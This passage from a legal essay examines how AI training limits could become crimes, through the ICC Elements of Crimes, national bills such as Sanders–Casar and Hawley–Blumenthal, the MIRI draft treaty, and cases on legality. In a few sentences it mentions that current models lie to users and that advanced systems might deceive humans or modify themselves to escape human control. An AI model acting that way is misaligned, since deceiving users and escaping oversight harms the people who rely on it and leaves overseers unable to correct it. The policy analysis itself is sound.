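Three pre-trial judges faced this conflict in the case of Omar Al Bashir, then president of Sudan. In July 2008, the prosecutor asked for a warrant to arrest him over the violence in Darfur. The charges included genocide against the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa ethnic groups.

Article 6 of the Statute copies the definition of genocide from the 1948 Genocide Convention, which does not mention a wider campaign. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda held that killing one person with intent to destroy the victim's group was enough for genocide, even if the group was never in real danger.

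For genocide, the Elements add the condition that the conduct must take place "in the context of a manifest pattern of similar conduct" against the group or be capable of destroying the group by itself. A lone killer who hoped to destroy a people but had no means of doing so would be guilty of genocide on the tribunals' reading but not under the Elements.

In the ICC (2009) decision of 4 March on the warrant, two of the three judges applied this condition. They reasoned as follows:

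1. Article 21 puts the Elements among the texts that the Court applies first. Judges may use other law only if those texts leave a gap that the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation cannot fill.
2. Judges must therefore apply the Elements unless they find an "irreconcilable contradiction" with the Statute. If they find one, the Statute prevails.
3. This reading is compatible with the word "assist" in Article 9. States amend the Elements and the Rules of Procedure and Evidence by the same majority, which also suggests that the two have similar force.
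4. The purpose of Article 9 is to tell people in advance what the crimes cover. If judges could apply the Elements or not as they pleased, they would seriously weaken the protection in Article 22.
5. The condition does not contradict Article 6. It also respects the rule of strict construction in Article 22(2) and fits the traditional view of genocide as the gravest crime.

The majority then read the condition strictly, holding that the crime of genocide is complete only when the conduct presents a "concrete threat" to the existence of the group or part of it.

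Judge Anita Ušacka disagreed with the majority's test. She pointed out that the introduction to the Elements repeats the words "shall assist" and adds "consistent with the Statute". She was not persuaded by the argument from Article 22(2), because that rule protects the definition of the crime, which in her view only the Statute contains. She also thought a "manifest pattern" meant a clear and systematic pattern of conduct, and that the majority had turned it into a requirement about results.

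She did not decide whether the condition was consistent with Article 6. The judges had already found reasonable grounds to believe there had been a widespread and systematic attack on civilians in Darfur, so she considered the condition met, whether or not it was required.

The decision is useful but limited authority. The prosecutor had accepted the condition in his application, so no party argued against it. The ruling on the Elements also did not decide the outcome, because the majority refused to include genocide in the warrant after finding too little evidence of intent to destroy the groups. The Appeals Chamber reversed that refusal in February 2010 because the pre-trial judges had applied the wrong standard of proof (Kreß 2015, *The ICC's First Encounter with the Crime of Genocide*). They issued a warrant for genocide that July.

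### Why an Element needs support in the Statute

Kreß (2009), in *The Crime of Genocide and Contextual Elements*, defends the majority's result for different reasons. He agrees with Judge Ušacka that Article 22(2) cannot settle the matter alone, because it applies only if there is ambiguity. His other grounds for the narrow reading are that Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word "genocide", described a coordinated plan, that the states negotiating the Genocide Convention never seriously discussed covering conduct that posed no real danger to a group, and that the Elements are themselves evidence of how states understand the crime.

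Even so, Kreß concedes that no words in the physical part of the Article 6 definition could support a contextual condition. He therefore bases the condition on the word "intent", arguing that a person intends to destroy a group only if destroying it is a realistic prospect, which normally requires a wider campaign. He rejects the phrase "concrete threat" as too strict.

The Appeals Chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had already taken the opposite view of the same condition in 2004. In the case of Radislav Krstić, it held that the condition was not part of customary international law at the time of his crimes, and it criticised the trial judges for relying on the Elements. Kreß replies that the appeal judges gave no real argument beyond the fact that the Convention does not mention the condition. The tribunal worked under its own statute and had no duty to apply the Elements,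 so its ruling does not contradict the majority on Article 21. But it shows that experienced judges can disagree about whether an Element adds to a crime or explains it.

### Narrowing, specifying and widening

The condition in Al Bashir's case made genocide harder to prove, so Article 22(2) supported the majority's conclusion and an accused person would have had no reason to complain. Article 22(2) would count against an Element that made a crime easier to prove. Such an Element could also breach Article 22(1) if it covered conduct that was not a crime under the Statute.

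Existing Elements do several different things:

| Crime | Words in the Statute | What the Elements add | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide by killing | Killing members of a group with intent to destroy it | A pattern of similar conduct, or conduct able to destroy the group | Narrows |
| Extermination | Includes inflicting conditions of life calculated to destroy part of a population | The killing must form part of a mass killing of civilians | Narrows |
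| Using blinding laser weapons | Laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness | Excludes blinding that is incidental to legitimate military use of lasers; defines permanent blindness | Narrows and specifies |
| Genocide by transferring children | "Children" | Under 18; the accused "knew, or should have known" their age | Specifies the age and widens the mental element |

The last example is the most interesting for AI because it shows that the Elements can set a numerical threshold for a term the Statute leaves undefined. Its rule on knowledge is riskier. Under Article 30, a person normally has to know the relevant circumstances, but this Element also covers someone who carelessly failed to learn a child's age. The introduction to the Elements allows exceptions to Article 30 that are "based on the Statute", and Article 6 contains no obvious basis for this one. A defendant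 who honestly believed that the children were adults could argue that the Assembly had widened the crime beyond the Statute.

A drafter can therefore use the Elements fairly safely to exclude cases or to give an open word a reasonable meaning, but using them to cover new conduct is much less safe. Even narrowing has a limit, because an Element that no defendant could satisfy would effectively repeal the crime and probably contradict the Statute.

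### How the Elements deal with poison and gas

The Statute makes it a war crime to use "poison or poisoned weapons" but does not define poison. According to Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(xvii) Employing poison or poisoned weapons*, part of an online guide to proving international crimes, the Elements require a substance that, in the ordinary course of events, kills people or seriously harms their health through its toxicity. Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(xviii) Employing asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases* gives the same test for gases, except that it also covers asphyxiating properties. The Assembly of States Parties repeated these tests when it drafted Elements for civil wars.

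A prosecutor must prove how much harm the substance normally does and how it does that harm, and toxicologists can give evidence on both. A gas that only made soldiers' eyes water would probably fail the first requirement, although the Statute sets no minimum level of harm. A substance that injured people only by burning would fail the second.

The test contains no list of chemicals and no minimum dose, so it can cover a newly invented poison without a vote. Someone drafting an AI crime might copy it by describing what a system does "in the ordinary course of events". That would be difficult to apply to a newly trained system, which has no record of normal use, whereas a substance has known effects on the body. This is the main reason a drafter might prefer a numerical threshold.

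For the crime of using weapons listed in the Statute's weapons annex, the Elements contain only a bracketed note, which postpones the drafting until the annex lists some weapons. The Statute gave the drafters nothing to explain, and they did not try to supply the missing list.

### Sample Elements for an AI crime

Suppose a new article of the Statute prohibited "large-scale training of an artificial intelligence system without authorisation from the body that runs the AI treaty". This wording and the Elements that follow are invented.

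1. The perpetrator trained an AI system or directed others to train it.
2. The training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The total includes the main training phase and any further training of the same system by the same developer.
3. The body that runs the AI treaty had not authorised the training.
4. The perpetrator knew that the training had used, or would use, more than the amount in Element 2.
5. The perpetrator knew that the body had not authorised the training.

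Element 2 depends on the word "large-scale" in the article, just as the age of 18 depends on the word "children". Without that word, the Assembly could still use a number to exclude small projects, but the article would cover every unauthorised training run, including one done for a student's homework.

Element 4 requires the accused to know the size of the run but does not require the accused to regard it as large. Under the introduction to the existing Elements, the accused likewise does not normally need to have personally made the value judgement in terms such as "inhumane" and "severe". An engineer who knew that a run had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP could not escape conviction by saying that this seemed small by industry standards.

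The counting rule needs to be drafted as carefully as the limit itself. If the Assembly deleted the words "by the same developer", a person who downloaded a very large model and adjusted it slightly would exceed the limit because the original developer's computing would count too. The crime would then cover conduct that few people would call "large-scale training", even though the limit hadn't changed.

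### Lowering the limit

Suppose the Assembly lowered the limit to 10^24 FLOP because developers had learned to build the same systems with less computing, and a company then trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The training run would meet Element 2, which it would not have met before the vote, even though the text of the Statute had not changed.

The prosecutor would rely on the Al Bashir majority to argue that there is no irreconcilable contradiction between "large-scale" and 10^24 FLOP. That argument might succeed, but it would be awkward to call a run of that size large-scale when the 16 chips in the estimate by Scher and colleagues could complete it in two years. If the Assembly lowered the threshold to 10^22 FLOP, which the same chips could reach in about a week, the contradiction would be hard to deny.

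The defence would answer that the majority had applied an Element that narrowed a crime. The majority's argument about advance notice would still help the prosecutor, since the Assembly had published the new limit before the run began. But their argument from strict construction would now favour the accused, because "large-scale" is at least ambiguous. The good evidence for this is that states had for years treated a run of this size as too small in their own Elements.

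A divided vote would weaken the prosecutor's position. Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, which Grover discusses, judges take account of later agreements "between the parties" on what a treaty means. The Assembly adopted the original Elements by consensus in 2002, so they could plausibly count as such an agreement. If 84 states voted for the lower AI limit and 41 voted against, it would be hard to say the parties had agreed.

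Under Judge Ušacka's approach, the judges would treat the new figure as guidance and decide for themselves whether the run was large-scale, so the company might well win.

### Raising the limit

If the Assembly raised the limit to 10^26 FLOP, perhaps because experts had concluded that smaller systems were harmless, a company that later used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall outside Element 2. Under the majority's test, the judges would acquit, since the article does not define where "large-scale" begins and 10^26 FLOP is a possible threshold.

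A prosecutor who preferred Judge Ušacka's view could argue that the Elements only assist the Court and that a run of this size is still large-scale in ordinary language. This argument is weak, because the company had followed a limit published by the Court's member states, and convicting it would cause the uncertainty that the majority wanted to avoid. The answer is less clear for someone who trained a system before the change, because it depends on whether a revised Element counts as a change in the law.

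The Elements are therefore most reliable when states want to relax a limit, but states will probably have more need to tighten limits on AI as training methods become more efficient.

### The objection about ratification

Critics could fairly say that lowering the limit this way would make law without ratification. Article 121(5) lets each state refuse an amendment to the existing crimes. If 84 states could widen an AI crime through the Elements, they could expose citizens of the other 41 to prison under a limit those countries' parliaments had never approved.

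The best argument for defining "large-scale" in the Elements is that judges would otherwise choose a figure during a trial, after the accused has acted. A public vote on the figure beforehand gives more warning, and every state that ratified the AI article would have known that Article 9 allowed such votes.

Drafters could strengthen this reply by putting a minimum threshold in the Statute. The article might cover only runs above 10^23 FLOP, while the first Elements set a higher threshold of 10^25. The Assembly could later lower the threshold in the Elements, but not below the minimum that states had ratified. The article would also have to make the Elements' threshold binding. Otherwise, a judge who treated the Elements as mere guidance could convict someone for a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP that the current Elements allowed. States might still hesitate to ratify a crime with such a low statutory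 minimum, since a later majority could lower the Elements' threshold to that level over their objections.

The reply is more convincing for the existing crimes than for AI. A person who forcibly transfers children in order to destroy an ethnic group does something terrible whether the Elements set the age at 16 or 18. In the sample AI crime, the number in the Elements could be the only difference between a criminal and an engineer doing ordinary work without a permit. The case for making states ratify the number therefore gets stronger the more the crime depends on it.

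## The case for leaving the crime to national law under an AI treaty

Governments would give up less control if each enforced AI limits in its own courts. On the fourth view, an AI treaty would prohibit certain work and require every party to punish it, while national legislatures and regulators would define the offence and keep it up to date. The Rome Statute would not change. States already enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention and the UN drug conventions this way.

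### Speed, licensing and graded penalties

A legislature may take years to create an offence, but it can then let a regulator set the technical limits. American export controls on AI chips work this way, and wilful breaches carry up to 20 years in prison. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing performance and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia designed versions for China that stayed under the second limit. A year later the department replaced that limit with a new test, without needing a vote in Congress. These rules govern sales rather than AI development, but they are existing law under which breaching a technical limit can lead to prison.

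The same powers can apply to finished models. Miotti (2026) reports in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, and that the company had to disable both. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the public, so fast regulation can also leave a company little time to adapt.

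A regulator can settle doubts about a limit before a developer acts, by publishing rules for counting compute, answering questions or licensing a particular training run. The International Criminal Court has no office that gives developers advance rulings, and its judges might first interpret a new limit when someone was already facing prison.

National penalties can also match the seriousness of the breach. Under Article 77 of the Rome Statute, the Court can fine a convicted person only in addition to a prison sentence. Prison would suit someone who secretly trained a forbidden system, but not a manager who reported a permitted training run a week late. A state can fine the manager, withdraw a licence after repeated breaches and keep prison for the worst cases. Many states can also punish the company, which the Court cannot do.

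### What Article IX would require of each state

Article IX of the MIRI draft agreement gives most of this work to a national agency. In the text on If Anyone Builds It, the agency would impose the penalties and receive reports of accidental discoveries. It would also have to stay in contact with researchers working near the restricted areas and tell them which categories are restricted.

The duty to inform researchers helps with legality. A scientist who had received the agency's letter could hardly deny knowing about the category, and a prosecutor could produce the letter at trial.

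International inspectors could help find breaches by interviewing people who used to work in restricted fields, tracking where those people now live and work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. They would report their findings to the Executive Council, the group of states that governs the agreement.

The article would need changes to serve as a basis for criminal law. Its duty to impose penalties covers only restricted research and not the training limits in Article IV, so a treaty meant to support prosecutions should apply the duty to both. The article also makes an agency responsible for imposing the penalties. An agency can issue fines, but in most legal systems only a court can send someone to prison.

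### Why restricted research is harder to define than a training limit

Article VIII sets the categories of restricted research, covering work that advances towards ASI and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues would begin with certain kinds of machine learning research and might extend the restrictions later.

Investigators can compare the total computing power used in a training run with a limit, but research has no such total. An engineer might find a way to train a medical model with half the usual computing power. The method would help hospitals, but it would also let someone else build a more capable system within the compute limit. Whether it contributes to ASI depends on how others use it, which the engineer cannot know at the time. A legislature would also have to decide when the crime begins, since the engineer might have the idea in March, test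 it in June and publish it in September.

The MIRI drafters seem aware of the problem. Article IX suggests embedding auditors in several kinds of organisation, including projects "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". If an expert has to work inside a project to tell whether it is lawful, a researcher may not be able to tell from the wording of a statute.

National law offers a way around this that would be awkward in the Rome Statute. In a hypothetical scheme, the agency would send a laboratory a written order to stop a named project. The laboratory could appeal, and it would commit a crime only if it continued after losing the appeal. The accused would then know exactly what the law forbade. But the first person to make a dangerous discovery would commit no crime, and might have put the result online before the order arrived.

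Limits on hardware are simpler. The agreement would prohibit keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. A legislature could make this a possession offence, and the police could prove much of the case by identifying and counting the chips.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 shows what a national offence might look like. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines in words, and impose a temporary pause on advanced AI that depends on a number.

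Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces the sponsors' press release. It describes artificial superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government".

Earlier that month, Sanders and Casar had used a broader definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only matched people at a hundred kinds of office work might have met this definition but would not meet the later one.

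The later wording is fairer to developers, but it leaves open which humans a system should be compared with. A system might know more than the average adult in nearly every subject but less than the leading specialist in most of them. The wording also includes no list of domains, so each side at a trial could draw up its own.

The House bill's pause is clearer, because the bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet public. The head of the department would adjust the figure every year, but changing the definition of superintelligence would presumably take another Act of Congress.

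After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

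Putting deception on that list is risky. Scher and colleagues report that current models already lie to users despite their developers' efforts to stop them, so a literal reading could cover products in everyday use. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. If the sponsors mean to cover only serious or deliberate deception, they should write that limit into the criminal statute.

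Prison terms of up to 20 years would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who recklessly broke the law. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The recklessness standard increases the risk that the unclear wording poses to developers, because a manager who suspected that a system might meet the definition but carried on could be guilty without knowing that it did. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit its intellectual property and other assets. The sponsors call these company penalties "the corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

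Neither version has become law. The House bill is before the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate bill is before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which could improve the proposal's chances. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs after early January 2027. President Trump could also veto the legislation. He told the UN General Assembly in September that his government would encourage superintelligence rather than restrain it, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

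### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the problem of different definitions

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a second American bill with a different threshold, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would require developers to submit systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

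This bill relies on daily fines rather than prison. It is also narrower, because the text on Congress.wiki defines "deploy" as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. A company that trained a very powerful system and used it only internally would therefore not have deployed it. No country appears to have enacted a prison sentence for developing an AI system above a stated limit.

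| Proposal | Main conduct covered | Numerical limit | Who could change the limit | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Large training runs and restricted research | 10^24 FLOP for a training run | The bodies that run the agreement | For each state to decide |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Developing or deploying superintelligence; work on advanced AI during the pause | 10^25 operations for the pause; none for superintelligence | The head of the new department, every year | 20 years in prison; closure of the company |
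| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Deploying advanced AI without taking part in the testing programme | 10^26 operations | Congress, on a proposal from the Secretary of Energy | Daily fines |

The differences would determine whether some real training runs were lawful. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A new run of that size would break the MIRI limit, but it would use only half the computing power that triggers the Sanders–Casar pause and a twentieth of the Hawley–Blumenthal figure. If three countries each adopted one of these limits, a company could do the same work lawfully by moving its data centre to a country with a higher limit.

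Extradition would also be harder, because most extradition arrangements require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. An engineer who broke a limit of 10^24 in one country could be safe from extradition in another with a limit of 10^25.

Definitions in words would differ too. The Sanders–Casar bill mentions the overthrow of the American government, and another country's legislature would probably name its own government or leave the example out. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill describes systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains, can operate autonomously for long periods and might modify themselves to escape human control. A prosecutor could meet the Sanders–Casar definition by proving superhuman ability alone, but that would not be enough under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition.

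### Legality in national courts

A crime defined in national law must still meet the demands of legality, which each country applies in its own way. American courts can strike down a criminal law for being too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court did this to a sentencing provision on crimes that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury", partly because it left unclear how much risk was enough. The Court distinguished laws that apply such a standard to the accused's actual conduct, so the decision would not necessarily defeat a ban on superintelligence. But a jury would have to judge what a system could do in circumstances that had never arisen, and the defence would certainly cite the case.

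European law may be easier to satisfy. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of a supermarket manager for selling products that counted as medicines, although French courts had disagreed about what that category covered. The court said that a law can be clear enough even if people need legal advice to understand it, especially if they are in business and can be expected to take care. An AI company with its own lawyers would have trouble arguing that it was owed a clearer law than the manager was.

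National regulators who set the figures also raise a constitutional question about how much lawmaking power a legislature may hand over.

### A common minimum definition

Supporters of national offences can address divergence between states' laws by putting a minimum definition in the treaty, as the Terrorist Financing Convention does. A hypothetical AI treaty might require each state to punish anyone who trains a system with what they know to be more than 10^24 FLOP, without permission from the treaty's technical body. The treaty would also include the rule for counting FLOP and set a minimum for the maximum sentence in each state. States could still set stricter limits.

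A training run above the common limit would then be a crime under every party's law, which would remove the main obstacle to extradition. Differences between national laws below that limit would matter less, because even the most permissive party would prohibit the largest runs.

A common limit would remove some of the flexibility that made national law attractive. A regulator could adjust the figure every year, but only to tighten it. To change the common limit, the parties would have to agree on a new one and then amend their own laws, and some legislatures would be slow to do so. National courts might also interpret the same words differently, as even the American justices in *Bond* did among themselves.

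### Governments that protect their own developers

A common definition does little if a government does not want to enforce it. The government might depend on the developer for military systems or tax revenue, or it might have ordered the forbidden work itself. Roll Call quotes Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A government that joined an AI treaty would presumably have dropped that view, but an election or a crisis with a rival could bring it back.

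Treaties can require a state either to extradite a suspect or to submit the case to its own prosecutors. Article 10 of the Terrorist Financing Convention imposes this duty, and Article IX of the MIRI draft could include the same one. The duty works best against a suspect who has fled abroad. If the suspect stays home, prosecutors can still decide that the evidence is too weak, and many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens.

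Article 17 of the Rome Statute lets the International Criminal Court take a case involving an existing international crime when a state is unwilling or unable to prosecute genuinely. The Court could not step in this way for an AI offence that existed only in national law. Adding the offence to the Statute would provide little backup in practice while the United States and China remained outside the Court.

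The MIRI draft relies on pressure between states, including sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a project. Inspectors' reports could reveal that a government had ignored a breach. Those reports would go to the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Each would have good reason to expose the other's failure to prosecute, but they could also agree to overlook each other's breaches.

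## Whether a crime may depend on a list that changes

Under three of the four views, a technical limit can change after states have created the crime, whether the limit is in an annex, the Elements of Crimes or national rules. Lawyers can call this a changing reference, meaning that a criminal provision takes part of its content from the current version of another text. Critics object that conduct can become criminal even though the article creating the crime has not changed.

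Courts in Europe and the United States have ruled on related provisions in cases about a state of emergency, beef labels and a designer drug. They reached different results, largely because they were protecting different things.

### The European Court's advice to Armenia

Robert Kocharyan was president of Armenia in 2008, when protests followed a disputed election. Ten people died, and he declared a state of emergency that restricted freedom of assembly and other rights for twenty days. In 2018, prosecutors charged him with overthrowing the constitutional order. Vogiatzis (2021), in *The Second Advisory Opinion by the Strasbourg Court under Protocol 16*, explains that this offence was added to the Criminal Code only in 2009, and that in 2008 an older offence of usurping power covered such conduct. The definition of the new offence also relied partly on articles of the Armenian Constitution.

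According to Aravot (2020), the trial court asked Armenia's Constitutional Court whether the charge respected legality, and Kocharyan raised similar questions in two applications of his own. The Constitutional Court then asked the European Court of Human Rights for advice. One of its questions was whether a crime that refers to a higher and more abstract law can be certain, accessible, foreseeable and stable enough to satisfy Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which contains the principle of legality.

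The European Court answered on 29 May 2020. It had surveyed 41 European states and found that all but two define some crimes by referring to provisions outside criminal law. It accepted the technique in principle and gave this guidance:

- The two texts together must let people foresee what conduct could make them liable, if necessary with legal advice.
- The clearest method is an explicit reference in a criminal provision that sets out the elements of the offence itself.
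- The other text may not extend the offence beyond the scope that the criminal provision gives it.
- The court that tries the case must decide whether the accused could have foreseen liability in the circumstances.

Strasbourg Observers' *Advisory Opinion No. 2* (2020) criticises the second point as ambiguous. If an explicit reference is only the "most effective" method, other methods must also be acceptable, but the Court did not explain when they are. Vogiatzis thinks the Court gave useful guidance and properly left the facts and national law to the Armenian judges.

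The opinion gives limited support to a changing list. The offence in Kocharyan's case referred to a constitution, whereas a limit on training compute might change every year.

The third point would matter most for AI. Suppose the Rome Statute prohibited "training runs above the limit in Annex I" and set no other size threshold. A prosecutor could argue that lowering the limit never extends the crime, because the article always covered whatever exceeded the limit in the annex. On that argument, the European Court's condition would exclude nothing. The condition makes more sense if the article itself must set an outer boundary, like the statutory minimum suggested for the Elements, and the annex can move the limit only within that boundary.

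### The German beef-labelling decision

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) also asks who decided that the conduct should be a crime. Its leading recent case began in March 2010 at a döner kebab manufacturer, where the manager had left 60 kg of fresh beef unlabelled and mislabelled another 106 kg. He confessed, and a local court fined him 25,000 euros. On appeal, the regional court in Berlin thought the offence was unconstitutional and referred the question to the BVerfG.

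The statute set a penalty of up to a year in prison for breaking a European rule on beef labelling, but only if a ministry had designated that particular breach as a crime. The ministry could do so by ordinance as far as necessary to enforce the European rules.

The federal government defended this arrangement by arguing that the ordinance referred to a fixed version of the European rules, that people in the meat trade knew those rules, and that the ministry had little choice about what to punish. It also thought that such a low maximum penalty did not require unusual precision.

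The BVerfG's *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Blankettstrafvorschrift des Rindfleischetikettierungsgesetzes* (2016) declared the blanket offence in Germany's Beef Labelling Act void. The court accepted that a legislature may refer to rules made by someone else, provided that people can tell which rules apply and that those rules have already been officially published. There is no constitutional difficulty if the legislature adopts the rules as they stand on the day it passes the law. If it also adopts future versions, it may lose responsibility for the content of its own law. The constitution allows this only within limits set by the principles of democracy, federalism and the rule of law.

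The judges added a stricter rule for crimes. Citizens must be able to foresee from the statute itself when they face punishment and what kind. The executive may make the offence more specific, but may not decide which conduct is criminal. The heavier the penalty, the more precise the statute must be. The beef law set the penalty but described the offence only in outline, so it did not meet this standard.

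The kebab manager could probably have found out what his labels had to show, since the ordinance cited the European rules article by article. He might therefore have lost under the European Court's foreseeability test. The German rule protected him because it also allows only parliament to decide what is a crime.

Bülte warned in *Weitreichende Sanktionslücken im Wirtschaftsstrafrecht durch die Entscheidung des BVerfG* (2016) that the decision could affect other economic offences built in the same way. In 2018 the government proposed repealing the ministry's ordinance (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rindfleischetikettierungsgesetzes und milchrechtlicher Bestimmungen*). However, the court has not rejected the technique itself. In *Verfassungsmäßigkeit einer Strafnorm des Lebensmittel-, Bedarfsgegenstände- und Futtermittelgesetzbuchs* (2020), the BVerfG upheld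 a food law offence that also relied on European rules and ministerial ordinances.

### Temporary drug listing in the United States

American drug law had a problem similar to the one AI limits would create. In the early 1980s, adding a dangerous new drug to the national schedules usually took six to twelve months. Traffickers used the delay to sell "designer drugs", which had similar effects to listed drugs but a slightly different chemical composition. In 1984, Congress therefore let the Attorney General list a drug temporarily through a shorter procedure.

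The Attorney General passed this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which used it in 1987 to list a drug known as Euphoria. While the temporary order was in force, agents found a working drug laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. A court convicted the couple of making Euphoria. They appealed, arguing that Congress had unconstitutionally given away its power to legislate.

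The U.S. Supreme Court's *Touby v. United States* (1991) unanimously upheld the convictions. Under American constitutional law, Congress may let another body make rules if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide that body. The Toubys conceded that Congress had done so but argued that criminal law requires more specific guidance. The justices left that question open, because they thought the statute was specific enough in any event. The Attorney General had to do all of the following:

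1. Find that listing the drug was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety.
2. Consider the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, the scale of the abuse and the risk to public health.
3. Publish the proposal 30 days in advance and consider any comments from the health secretary.
4. For the strictest schedule, find that the drug had a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision.

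The couple also objected that the official who prosecutes drug crimes should not write the list. The justices replied that the separation of powers concerns the division of power among the three branches of government and does not prevent one executive official from doing both jobs.

The statute barred direct appeals against a temporary order, but the justices held that a defendant could still challenge the order at trial, and that this was enough. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Blackmun, thought the Constitution required that opportunity when officials write rules that people can be imprisoned for breaking.

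### Why the three results differ

The strongest contrast is between the German and American cases, because in both an executive body completed the definition of the crime. Congress had prohibited making drugs on the strictest schedule and described the kind of drug that belonged there. The agency then decided whether Euphoria fitted that description. The German legislature had described a field of regulation, and the ministry chose which breaches of it deserved criminal punishment.

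The German constitution requires a statute to settle the essential conditions of criminal liability, while the main question under the American test is whether Congress gave the agency adequate guidance. The European Court was concerned with whether the accused could foresee liability, and had no reason to protect any particular parliament. It would probably accept a limit from an expert body if the criminal provision set the outer boundary and people received fair notice.

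### How human rights law could reach the Court

None of these rulings binds the International Criminal Court. The European opinion does not bind the Armenian court that requested it, and the other two decisions apply national constitutions. If the Statute and international law leave a gap, Article 21(1)(c) allows judges to derive general principles from national legal systems. But decisions from two constitutional courts that use different tests are weak evidence of one.

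Article 21(3) of the Statute may give a defendant a better way to challenge a changed AI limit. It requires the Court's interpretation and application of the law to be "consistent with internationally recognized human rights". The annex or the Elements would be part of the law the Court applies, so Article 21(3) would cover them. Legality is an internationally recognized right, and Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects it in much the same words as the European Convention. The 2020 opinion would then be persuasive evidence of what legality requires when a crime refers to another text.

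The prosecutor could answer that the opinion is regional advice about a constitution, and that point has some force. The prosecutor could also answer that the Statute's own articles already protect legality. That does not defeat the argument, because Article 22 does not explain how to treat a reference to another text, and the opinion addresses that question.

A successful argument would probably change how judges read the limit without removing it from the Statute. The German court annulled a provision, but the Court has no express power to do so, and lawyers disagree about whether Article 21(3) would let judges refuse to apply a clear provision. Judges could more easily hold that a new limit has no criminal effect until it is published, or that doubtful wording does not cover a run already under way.

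### The updating power in the MIRI draft agreement

Under Article III of the MIRI draft agreement, the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body normally proposes changes to technical definitions, but in urgent cases can make them alone and immediately. This power covers the compute thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. A change made this way lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the United States or China could block approval.

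Scher and colleagues wanted the technical body to act quickly and the main powers to make the final decision. The comparison below shows what a criminal statute would have to add if it adopted the same limits.

| Feature | Temporary drug listing in *Touby* | Urgent change under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reason required | Necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety | Inaction poses a security risk |
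| Further criteria | Three factors on abuse and health, plus the criteria for the schedule | None in Article III |
| Warning before it takes effect | 30 days | None |
| Duration | One year, plus six months if permanent listing is under way | Thirty days, unless the Council approves |
| Challenge by the accused | As a defence at trial | No provision in Article III |

The American law gives people thirty days to react before a listing takes effect. Under the MIRI draft, an urgent limit could take effect and expire in the same period. Its short duration is a protection, and so is the requirement that the United States and China agree to extend it. But nothing in Article III prevents the Director-General from announcing the same change again on the thirty-first day.

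A criminal provision that named the MIRI thresholds "as changed under Article III" would contain an explicit reference, as the European Court recommends. Its weak point would be foreseeability, because a developer could break the law by continuing work that was legal that morning, without having heard of the change. The Director-General's power to change the thresholds also has no lower limit. The Director-General could cut the limit from 10^24 to 10^20 FLOP, which would extend the crime to small projects that its drafters never discussed.

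Under the German test, changing the threshold is easier to defend than changing the restricted research categories. Article IV already prohibits training runs that are too large, so the Director-General would only make "too large" more specific. Moving the boundaries of restricted research could criminalize a whole line of scientific work, which is much closer to what the German ministry did. The possible punishment also counts against such a power, because the beef offence carried at most a year in prison, while the International Criminal Court can impose up to thirty years, or life in extreme cases.

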